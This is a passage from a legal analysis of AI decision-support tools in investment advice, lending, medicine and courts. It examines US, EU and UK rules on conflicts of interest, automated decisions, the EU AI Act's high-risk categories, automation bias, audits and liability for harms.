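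The adviser's ignorance creates a gap in the rule on conflicts. If the extra $500 did not affect the adviser's pay, it gave them no personal incentive, so the duty to mitigate individual incentives may not apply. The firm still had to identify and at least disclose its own conflict, and it could not put its interests ahead of the client's. An SEC examiner who found the revenue setting would have a good case on that last point, because the firm had deliberately let its earnings influence the order. The client's file alone would show only a suitable fund and an adviser with no apparent reason to favour it.

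If the firm is an investment adviser, the result depends heavily on what it discloses. Telling the client that the firm earns more from some funds would reveal part of the problem. To give informed consent, the client would probably also need to know that the tool used those earnings to rank the funds. Few clients are likely to learn this, because most advisers' brochures do not mention AI.

The withdrawn proposal would have dealt with this case more straightforwardly, because the tool guided an investment, the adviser passed its result to the client, and the ranking took the firm's revenue into account. The firm would have had to examine the revenue setting before the meeting and, if the setting put the firm's interest ahead of the client's, as it appears to have done, remove it or neutralise its effect. These duties would have applied even if the adviser knew nothing about the setting.

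In the UK, the source of the extra revenue matters most, because advisers generally cannot accept commission from fund companies for personal recommendations to retail clients. If the 0.40% was such a commission, accepting it would break the rules regardless of how the tool ordered the list. The ban removes a common reason for biased rankings without requiring anyone to inspect the software.

The firm might instead earn more because its own group manages the first fund. That can be lawful, but the firm must take appropriate steps to prevent or manage the conflict, and it may rely on disclosure only as a last resort. The suitability rules would not help the client much, because all five funds were suitable. The FCA has a stronger argument under the Consumer Duty, because ranking funds by the firm's revenue is hard to reconcile with acting in good faith. The client could also suffer foreseeable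 harm if the first fund cost more or served them less well than the others.

The FCA would still have to find the bias. Firms must monitor their customers' outcomes, and sales records could show an unusually large share of clients in the 0.40% fund. Bias is easier to detect in financial cases than in the research memo or the chart summary because an auditor can compare a firm's revenue figures with its advice, even if every individual recommendation looks reasonable.

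### When a loan officer relies on a score

A loan officer acts for the bank and owes the applicant no duty to recommend the best loan. US law protects applicants in other ways, such as by requiring lenders to explain refusals. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. It cannot say only that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

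Under the official commentary on the regulation, if a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons given must relate to the factors it scored. If a person judged the application, the reasons must relate to the factors in the applicant's record that the person actually reviewed. If the bank uses both methods in turn, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed.

A notice giving the reason for a refusal works reasonably well when a score rejects someone outright, but less well when the score influences the loan officer first. Suppose an officer sees "12% chance of default", then reads the application more critically and refuses it because the applicant changed jobs last year. The notice gives the job change as the reason, which is what the officer believes. If the officer would have overlooked the job change after seeing a 4% risk, the notice leaves out an important part of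 the explanation, and neither the applicant nor the officer may realise it.

The duty to explain a refusal gives banks an indirect reason to choose software they can explain, because a bank that cannot work out why its software gave a low score will struggle to write a lawful notice. If the refusal rests partly on a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used and the main factors that lowered it. Applicants can use this information to challenge errors in their records, but it does not show them how the bank displayed the score to its staff.

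Bank supervisors focus more on whether the score is sound. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal bank regulators replaced 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a wrong or misused model will lead to losses or bad decisions. The new guidance is likely to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the approach as risk-based, so a bank can put more effort into the models that matter most to it.

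The guidance creates no binding duty. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three regulators, as stating that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators also withdrew a 1997 document on how examiners should assess credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). A bank still has a commercial reason to test its scores, because it loses money on bad loans, but it has less commercial reason to worry about refusing good applicants.

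The new guidance covers conventional AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. A loan officer could therefore see a default score that is covered by the guidance next to a generative AI summary of the applicant's finances that is not. The summary might give more prominence to one missed payment than to ten years of regular ones, which could affect how the officer interprets the score.

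A standard accuracy check of a credit score would show whether about 12% of borrowers given a 12% risk of default later default, but not whether officers make better decisions after seeing that number, or whether they would decide differently if the screen showed an 88% chance of repayment. A bank could test this by giving its officers the same past applications with different displays. US law also puts little weight on whether the score effectively determined the decision, which was the central issue when the EU's highest court ruled on credit scores from the German company SCHUFA.

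## When a score or summary counts as a decision in EU and UK law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is software rejecting an online credit application without human review. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The limits are tighter for health data. People subject to these decisions can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

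Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it generally does not apply if a person at the bank or hospital makes the decision, however much software contributed. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities advised that token human involvement is not enough to avoid Article 22. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. This advice deals with a clerk who approves whatever the screen shows, but it is less useful when a score has already shaped the view of someone with real authority.

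### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that predict whether a consumer will repay a loan. It calculates them by comparing the consumer with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

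The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to act on OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it was, if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

Article 22 of the GDPR has three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include calculating the probability that somebody will repay. Second, the decision must be solely automated, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was. Third, the decision must affect the person significantly. The CJEU relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused a consumer loan "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

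The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision. OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. Nor could she get one from the bank, because a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. The CJEU called this a gap in legal protection and closed it by treating the scoring itself as the decision. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the Wiesbaden court had to determine whether German law provided one.

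### How far the ruling reaches

The ruling depends heavily on the facts the Wiesbaden court supplied, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. The CJEU did not specify how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it, or how to distinguish following a score from agreeing with it.

If a bank refuses nearly every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 10%, a score of 12% probably counts as a decision because it almost always leads to refusal. If loan officers instead approve a third of those applicants, the score probably does not count as a decision, even though it may have made every officer read the application more critically. Article 22 applies either in full or not at all, so it does not protect an applicant whose refusal was only partly due to the score.

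It is also uncertain whether the ruling covers a bank that calculates its own scores. Such a bank can explain its scores, so the argument about a gap in protection is weaker, but the court's broad definition of a decision would still cover those scores.

Most clinical scores are further from the SCHUFA facts. In the trauma-care experiment, 12 of 35 clinicians ignored the AI's recommendations, whereas a low score in SCHUFA led to refusal in "almost all cases". The score in the Swedish mammography trial is a better candidate for a decision, because it determined whether one radiologist or two would read a scan. A court would still have to decide whether losing the second reader significantly affects a woman, which is debatable because screening with AI found more cancers overall.

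The ruling would also be hard to apply to risk scores for defendants, since US judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment departed from it fairly often. In the EU, a separate directive covers data that criminal courts use and similarly restricts solely automated decisions.

A summary is even harder to treat as a decision. The court relied on a visible link between a low score and a refusal, but a chart summary has no threshold. The patient would have to show that doctors almost always did what the summary implied, even though the summary stated no conclusion to compare with theirs.

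### Explaining a score

In a ruling of 27 February 2025 on the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU considered what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency had automatically assessed the customer's finances as inadequate.

The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. The agency could not meet this duty by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The court suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, for example that two fewer missed payments would have lifted the score above the threshold. If an agency claims that an explanation would reveal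 trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's right.

This is a sensible standard, and more useful to most people than an algorithm would be. But it covers only how the agency reached the score, not how the bank displayed it or how a loan officer interpreted it. The standard also applies only if the score counts as an automated decision.

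### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's finances, health, behaviour or other characteristics.

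Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. British organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use health data and other sensitive information. Ministers can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

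The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, advised under the old Article 22 that human reviewers should weigh up a recommendation, consider all the available input data, take other factors into account and be able to go against the recommendation. In June 2025 the ICO announced plans to update its guidance on automated decisions and to prepare a statutory code of practice.

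The UK test refers to profiling, which happens before the human decides, so it is better suited to catching earlier influence than a check on who signed the form. If a loan officer has the authority to reject a score but sees little except the score, the reference to profiling gives the applicant a good argument that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. That argument would be harder to make if the officer read the whole application after seeing "12% chance of default", even if the number affected how the officer read all of it.

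The doctor in the invented emergency case would easily pass. The doctor did not open the full chart, and so did not consider all the available data, but did examine the patient and choose the treatment, which nobody would sensibly call a decision by software. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after the UK had left the EU.

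### Which systems are high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (European Parliament and Council, 2024) regulates AI by its level of risk. Its strictest requirements, short of outright bans, apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Classification depends on the purpose that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, intends for it. The Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

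Most high-risk clinical systems are classed that way because they are medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law generally requires that assessment for software that provides information used to decide on diagnosis or treatment. Some software that US law exempts because it only informs a doctor would therefore be high-risk in the EU. Software that only stores records or performs simple searches is not a device.

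Annex III also includes emergency uses such as classifying emergency calls, deciding which ambulance goes first and triaging patients who need urgent care. A model like the one in the crisis-hotline experiment would probably be high-risk whether it recommended calling the police or only flagged a risk of violence. A provider would therefore gain nothing under the Act by replacing prescriptive wording with descriptive wording.

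In finance, Annex III covers systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, except those that detect fraud. It does not cover scores for companies. The European Commission's draft would also exclude a score for the owner of an unincorporated business if it used only business data. This is odd, because the same draft counts sole traders as natural persons when they act commercially. Annex III does not list investment advice, so the tool that ranked funds by the firm's revenue would not be high-risk.

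Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret the facts and the law, and apply the law to a particular case. It also covers similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover a lawyer's use of the same software to advise a client.

The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amending regulation postponed both dates when it took effect six days before the earlier one, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

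| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including manipulative techniques |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general provisions, apart from those with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring and help for judges |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
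| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a company has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling the same product. A credit-scoring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years if its design stayed the same. Providers of AI summaries may benefit less because they often replace the underlying language model, though whether a replacement counts as a significant change depends on the product.

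The European Parliament and Council also allowed the Commission to limit some requirements for regulated products, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases, so developers of medical software may not know exactly which rules they face until a year before the rules apply.

### The exemption for preparatory tasks

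Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a system must meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or carries out a preparatory task. The Commission wants regulators to read all four narrowly.

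A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. This rules out ordinary consumer credit scores, since the parties in the SCHUFA case agreed that scoring was profiling. A provider also cannot get the exemption by splitting a product into harmless-looking modules, because the European Commission would assess them as a single system if their combined outputs materially influence an individual decision.

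Providers decide for themselves whether a system qualifies. They must document their reasoning before selling the system, show that reasoning to the authorities on request, and enter the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept the database entry but removed the summary of the provider's reasons. An outsider can therefore see which condition a provider relied on, but not why the provider thought it applied.

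The most detailed examples concern judges and come from the European Commission. It treats a system that drafts rulings as high-risk, even for small claims. A tool that only extracts the relevant facts from claims and groups similar ones can qualify as preparatory. The Commission places a tool that builds a chronology from the evidence outside the category altogether, because the tool organises material without evaluating it.

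That reasoning is doubtful. A person or a piece of software has to decide which events belong in the chronology and which facts are relevant. If a tool leaves out a phone call that contradicts a witness, the judge may never think to look for it. The Commission recognises this problem with hearing transcripts. It does not treat transcription as high-risk, but says a system that also summarises or selects the key arguments could be. There is no clear reason to treat the selection of events differently.

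One exempt example is a tool that compares a judge's draft ruling with the case file and lists factual questions the draft seems to have missed. The exemption suits this tool because the judge has already formed a view and the tool suggests no answers.

### The chart summary and the research memo

The preparatory-task exemption would probably not apply to the chart summary in the emergency case, because the exemption covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and summarising a patient's record is not one of them. If the summariser is a medical device that needs outside assessment, it is high-risk, and its provider cannot avoid that classification by arguing that it only does preparatory work for a doctor. If it is not a device or part of one, and the provider does not intend it for emergency triage, it is not high-risk and needs no exemption.

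Much therefore depends, as in the US, on whether the provider describes the product as a diagnostic aid or only as a faster way to read records. The 2026 amendments may also help a provider that builds a summariser into an existing device, because they exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of "user assistance" or "service efficiency" from the definition of a safety component. The exclusion does not apply if a malfunction would endanger health, and it is unclear whether a summariser that puts a knee operation on the last line has malfunctioned.

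If the provider did sell the summariser for emergency triage, the exemption would matter. Although extracting diagnoses and dates from a record looks preparatory, this summary could easily have influenced the outcome, because it put heart failure first for a doctor who had little time to read further. That influence would be enough to defeat the exemption. Software that picks out a patient's most important health problems is also arguably evaluating the patient's health, and therefore profiling, which would defeat the exemption on its own.

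The research memo falls outside Annex III because a private lawyer commissioned it. The same tool would be high-risk if the vendor intended it for the judge. The tool analysed the facts of the claim, selected precedents and indicated how they applied, and the European Commission expressly denies the exemption from high-risk status to systems that do this.

The result changes if the judge uses an advanced search engine instead, because the Commission regards searching a public case-law database and summarising the results as a narrow procedural task. A judge could type in a few keywords and get the same ten cases from an exempt system, with the six losses at the top. The law treats the two systems differently because of the vendor's analysis of the facts, but the order of the cases could influence the judge in much the same way.

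### Article 14 and automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including through suitable interface tools. The overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

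The article also mentions automation bias, which is unusual in a product law. Providers must enable overseers to remain aware of this bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision. But awareness may not reduce the bias, and a general warning, like the written cautions in the *Loomis* case, does not specify how far to correct for it.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, point out that Article 14 gives little detail on how oversight should work in a clinic. They imagine a hospital that buys an accurate diagnostic system, asks doctors only to check its suggestions, and gives each doctor more patients because checking is quick. The doctors would still be allowed to override the system but would not have time to. This could happen even if the provider had designed a good interface,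 because the hospital set the workload.

Article 9 may be more useful for the chart summary. It requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health and reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible. A provider that knows emergency doctors often read only the top of a summary would struggle to deny that the resulting risk is foreseeable. It might have to test where recent operations appear in the summary, or mark them so that a hurried reader sees them. Nobody has yet had to apply Article 9 in this way, and the Commission may limit this requirement, among others, for medical devices.

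### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU AI Act applies to every AI system, high-risk or not. It bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique leads somebody to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

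The ban also covers harm to "another person", so it could apply when a tool manipulates a doctor and a patient is harmed. Practice Fusion's opioid alert comes close, because a drug company paid for a prompt that would make doctors prescribe more. But the alert might not count as AI, because the Act's definition requires a system that infers how to produce its output, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

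None of the three invented cases would clearly break the ban. Nobody used the order of the chart summary as a technique to influence readers, and the memo's vendor was responding to customer complaints. The fund ranking is the most suspect, since the firm hid a factor that served its own interests. But the client still received a suitable fund, so a regulator would struggle to prove significant harm. The regulator could deal with that firm much more easily under the conflict-of-interest rules in finance.

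### The explanation paradox

*The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (Ankolekar, 2026) describes an AI system that gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of being cancer. The radiologist has the probability and a heat map of the regions the software weighted most heavily, but cannot answer when the patient asks why the software rated the nodule as likely cancer.

The GDPR right to meaningful information is tied to automated decisions, but a clinician usually remains in charge of a patient's care. Ankolekar calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. A hospital that let software diagnose alone would owe the patient more information about the software's logic than one that kept a doctor involved.

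A doctor who thought about a case but relied on the software's score more than they realised may give the patient a sincere explanation that leaves out the software's role. Patients are better placed in the two clearer cases. If the doctor really did the reasoning, the patient does not need the software's, because the doctor can explain the diagnosis, and rules on informed consent generally require doctors to discuss the treatment and its alternatives. If doctors almost always follow the score, the patient can invoke the SCHUFA ruling and argue that the score was the decision.

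Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that are based on the system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so the right still applies when a human is in charge.

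Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III, but most clinical AI is high-risk because it is a medical device. Ankolekar presents the Act as giving patients a legal basis to seek explanations of AI-driven recommendations, which is true for emergency triage but not for the lung scan. The paradox is therefore worse for patients than Ankolekar suggests, and a person refused a loan has a stronger right to an explanation than one told that a nodule is probably cancer.

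The loan applicant may also have to wait to use the right to an explanation under Article 86. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments that postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk did not mention it. But a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027. Once the applicant can use the right, they should learn more than they would from a notice that lists only the officer's reasons. The bank would have to explain the score's role as well as the applicant's recent change of job, though it could not describe an effect on the officer that nobody had noticed.

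The woman in the emergency case could not use Article 22, and she could use Article 86 only if the hospital had used the summariser for triage. She would still have the GDPR's ordinary right to a copy of her personal data, which applies whether or not a decision was automated. An AI summary of her chart is personal data, so if the hospital had kept it, she could normally obtain a copy and see that her knee operation was on the last line.

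## Does reviewing the final decision catch earlier influence?

A copy of the AI summary would not tell the woman in the emergency case whether the doctor would have ordered a scan if her knee operation had come first. Someone reviewing the diagnosis could not tell either. The argument that reviewers miss influence of this kind has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Most legal and professional duties apply at the point where a professional accepts or rejects a tool's output.
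2. Presentation can change a professional's conclusion even when every statement is true.
3. The professional rarely sees what a different presentation would have shown.
4. A reviewer of a single case asks whether the decision was acceptable, and several different decisions may be.
5. Reviewers of single cases therefore miss some of the influence that tools have before a decision.

The conclusion leaves open how common such influence is, whether it does harm, and whether other methods could detect it.

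### Where the duties apply

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents, 23 of them enacted or proposed laws. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some require that a person be free to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them concern what a person does when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. But Green defined human oversight that way from the start, so the survey shows that such rules are common, not that other kinds are rare.

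*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) argues that lawmakers focus on the person involved in a particular decision because that person is easy to identify and regulate. On their reading, Article 22 of the GDPR applies to "only the very last step", so it can miss automated decisions earlier in a chain and background systems that inform or constrain a later human decision. The paper predates the SCHUFA ruling, under which Article 22 applies earlier, to the score itself, if lenders draw strongly on it.

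Most duties apply to the final decision, but some important ones start earlier. English law may require professionals to investigate an AI system before using it for clients and to check that someone has tested it enough for the task, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. British doctors must take account of a patient's history, and California's revised comment would cover a lawyer's inputs as well as the tool's outputs.

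The earlier duties mostly concern whether a tool is suitable and accurate. A hospital could meet its duty to test a tool by thoroughly checking that every treatment the tool lists is correct, without ever comparing two ways of ordering the list or learning how the list affects the doctors who read it.

### What the professional can see

There is good evidence that prescriptive wording changes professionals' conclusions, but less evidence that the order of facts does. Green describes a subtler effect in simulated bail and sentencing decisions, where seeing a risk score led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, apparently without realising it. A judge influenced in this way could reject the score as too high and still pass a different sentence than they would have without seeing it, because the score had made risk the main issue.

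Professionals find it hard to notice a tool's earlier influence on their own work. LexBlog's *AI Security* (2026) says that human reviewers in settings such as legal practice are in the loop "only within a narrow slice of the process" and often cannot see the tool's assumptions, intermediate steps or data sources.

Professionals can catch many omissions by consulting the source material, especially when it is short. The lawyer in the invented contract dispute could have read all ten rulings and seen which court decided each, and the emergency doctor could have opened the chart.

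Checking everything takes time, though, and people may not do it well. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked small groups of experts in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study did not involve clinical decisions, and the researchers set the time limit, but hospitals also limit doctors' time. LexBlog expects organisations to cut back on review, sometimes informally, as the volume of AI output grows and staff come to trust it.

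Consulting the source does not help when everything relevant is already on the screen and only its order influences the decision. To find out whether the order had swayed them, doctors would have to judge the same case again with the order reversed and no memory of their first judgment.

### A hypothetical list of two treatments

Suppose a tool lists two treatments for a condition, A and B, and specialists consider both acceptable. In this invented example, 60% of patients receive A when it appears first and 45% when it appears second. Suppose also that listing a treatment first never makes a doctor less likely to choose it.

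Among 1,000 patients, 600 receive treatment A if the tool lists it first and 450 if the tool lists it second, so the order changes the treatment of about 150 people. Suppose the tool lists A first and a reviewer reads all 1,000 files. Every case passes, because each file contains a correct diagnosis, a recognised treatment and perhaps a sensible reason for it. The reviewer also can't identify the 150, because nothing in their files distinguishes them from the 450 patients who would have received A anyway.

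English courts allow for disagreement among competent doctors. Under the *Bolam* test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion supports what the doctor did and that opinion can withstand logical analysis. Any fair reviewer needs to make a similar allowance, but it is smaller where the law or the facts permit only one answer. For example, a lawyer who told a client that a binding precedent did not exist would fail any review.

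Some reviewers also examine how a professional reached the decision. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians who consult chatbots to record why they did so, what they asked, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Such a record could expose a leading question. But clinicians can record only the influences they noticed. A clinician might sincerely write that they chose drug A because it is taken as one tablet a day, even though this was equally true of drug A when other patients were given drug B.

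Patients may undo some of the effect of the tool's ordering, because doctors generally have to discuss the alternatives with them. But a doctor may present the options to the patient in the same order.

### Does it matter?

If the two treatments are equally good, cost the same and suit patients equally well, the order does no harm. It matters if they differ in a way the reviewer does not consider. If A costs $1,000 more, putting it first adds $150,000 to the bill for these 1,000 patients. The order would also matter if A's manufacturer had paid to have it listed first, as the opioid maker paid for Practice Fusion's alert, or if many of the 150 would have preferred B's side effects.

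Influence can also be beneficial. If A turns out to work slightly better, the order will have helped most of those 150 patients. The example therefore shows a failure to detect influence, and calling that influence harmful would require other evidence. A hospital that reviewed only single cases would also miss the good effects, and might unknowingly lose them at the next software update.

Another objection is that human colleagues also frame choices. A consultant who always mentions A before B could sway junior doctors just as much, and nobody proposes to regulate the order of a consultant's sentences. The comparison is fair, and the problem is older than AI. But a single tool with a fixed order pushes everyone the same way, while colleagues differ. If half of them mention A first and half mention B first, 525 of the 1,000 patients receive A, and neither treatment gains from its position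 across the hospital. Consultants who all trained under the same professor might also push everyone the same way, so the difference is one of degree.

### What an audit could find

Someone who reviews many cases together can find problems that a reviewer of single cases misses. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. It uses combined data from days or weeks of decisions to prevent future harm, for example by checking whether an AI treats different groups fairly.

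An audit could plausibly catch the effect in the treatment example, but it would need a comparison, because a 60% share for treatment A means little on its own. Suppose the hospital reversed the list and compared the last 500 patients before the change with the first 500 after it. The number receiving A would fall from 300 to 225, a drop that chance would very rarely produce. A doctor who compared only 50 patients from each period would see a fall from 30 to about 22, which could easily be chance.

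Even the larger comparison could mislead if a new guideline or a price change took effect in the same month. Someone would also have to suspect that order mattered, since auditors count only what they have decided to look for. Still, the objection is right that earlier influence can show up in the totals even when no single file reveals it, so the argument applies only to the review of single cases.

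### Liability for following or rejecting advice

Hospitals and software companies have more reason to look for such patterns if they must pay for the harm. Medical liability is usually based on fault, as Giorgetti and colleagues explain. A court hears from experts and decides whether the doctor met the accepted standard of care.

American malpractice law judges doctors by whether they gave standard care, so neither following nor rejecting AI advice settles a case. A doctor who gives standard care is usually safe from liability, even if the patient does badly or the doctor ignored unusual AI advice that turned out to be right. The risk is greatest for a doctor who abandons standard care to follow AI advice. This gives cautious doctors a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway, at least until using it becomes part of standard care.

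In July 2026, Lavy, Munden and colleagues concluded in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that existing law can deal with most AI harms. They wrote on behalf of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by a senior judge, whose statement is persuasive but not binding. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), professionals may be negligent in how they use AI, and also in failing to use it where a competent colleague would have. One of the taskforce's examples is a radiologist who does not use a system that is good at finding tumours.

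| What the professional did | Likely position in English law |
|---|---|
| Followed a wrong output without proper oversight | Probably negligent |
| Followed a wrong output after using the tool with reasonable care | Has a good argument that there was no negligence |
| Rejected a correct output | Not negligent if responsible professional opinion supports the choice and withstands logical analysis |
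| Did not use a tool that competent colleagues would have used | May be negligent |
| Chose the first of two acceptable treatments | No obvious negligence |

A patient who cannot show that the doctor was negligent may still have a claim against the hospital. Hospitals owe patients a duty of safe treatment that they cannot pass on to anyone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks a body with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that AI causes, even if it was not careless in allowing the AI to be used. The hospital may then try to recover the money from the software's developer, usually under their contract. The hospital's duty helps a patient injured by a wrong output, but it would probably not help one who received an acceptable treatment from an accurate list.

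A claimant must also prove causation, which in English courts normally means showing that the harm would probably not have happened without the negligence. In the treatment example, suppose treatment A injures a patient and a court accepts that the supplier was careless in how it ordered the list. The order made the difference for 150 of the 600 patients who received A, so there is a 25% chance that it did so for this patient. Each of the 600 would lose such a claim, although the order changed the treatment that 150 of them received.

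Courts sometimes relax this rule when several breaches of duty each made a material contribution to one injury, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not do so for AI. This exception would be hard to apply to the list, because its order either changed a patient's treatment or had no part in the injury.

### Claims against the maker

In England, companies that make decision support are less exposed to liability than those whose systems act alone. Pinsent Masons reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. According to SCL's account, developers of narrow, specialised tools may often owe a duty of care, while developers of general-purpose models will usually be less exposed when someone else uses the model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way. A chart summariser built on a general model could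 involve both kinds of developer.

Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, mostly covers AI inside physical products in the UK. Clyde & Co think radiology equipment with built-in AI might qualify but a chatbot probably does not. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law review article, identifies a similar weakness in existing negligence and product liability schemes, because contractual limits and other obstacles put distance between the companies that create AI products and the harm those products cause.

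EU liability rules are about to become stricter. The new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including psychological injury, regardless of fault (Covington, 2025). Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December, a date that lawmakers recently corrected, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Pinsent Masons reports that Germany's new act abolishes the old cap on damages, and that AI tools that support medical decisions will be subject to strict liability there. Older products stay under the previous rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. An older summariser could soon be covered if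 its maker replaces the underlying language model.

The directive covers injury to people but not lost money, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, so in the three invented cases only the patient with an undiagnosed blood clot could try to use it. The manufacturer that settled for too little and the investor in the more profitable fund could not. The patient would still have to show that the summariser was less safe than people may expect. Its maker might reply that every line was true and that the complaint is about information, which the directive does not treat as a product. No court has yet decided how the directive applies to true facts presented in a misleading order.

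A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that it excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies an incentive to describe their products as having a "human in the loop". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament's centrist parties are now divided over whether to bring AI liability rules back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a centre-left Italian member of the Parliament, about the gaps left by the withdrawal.

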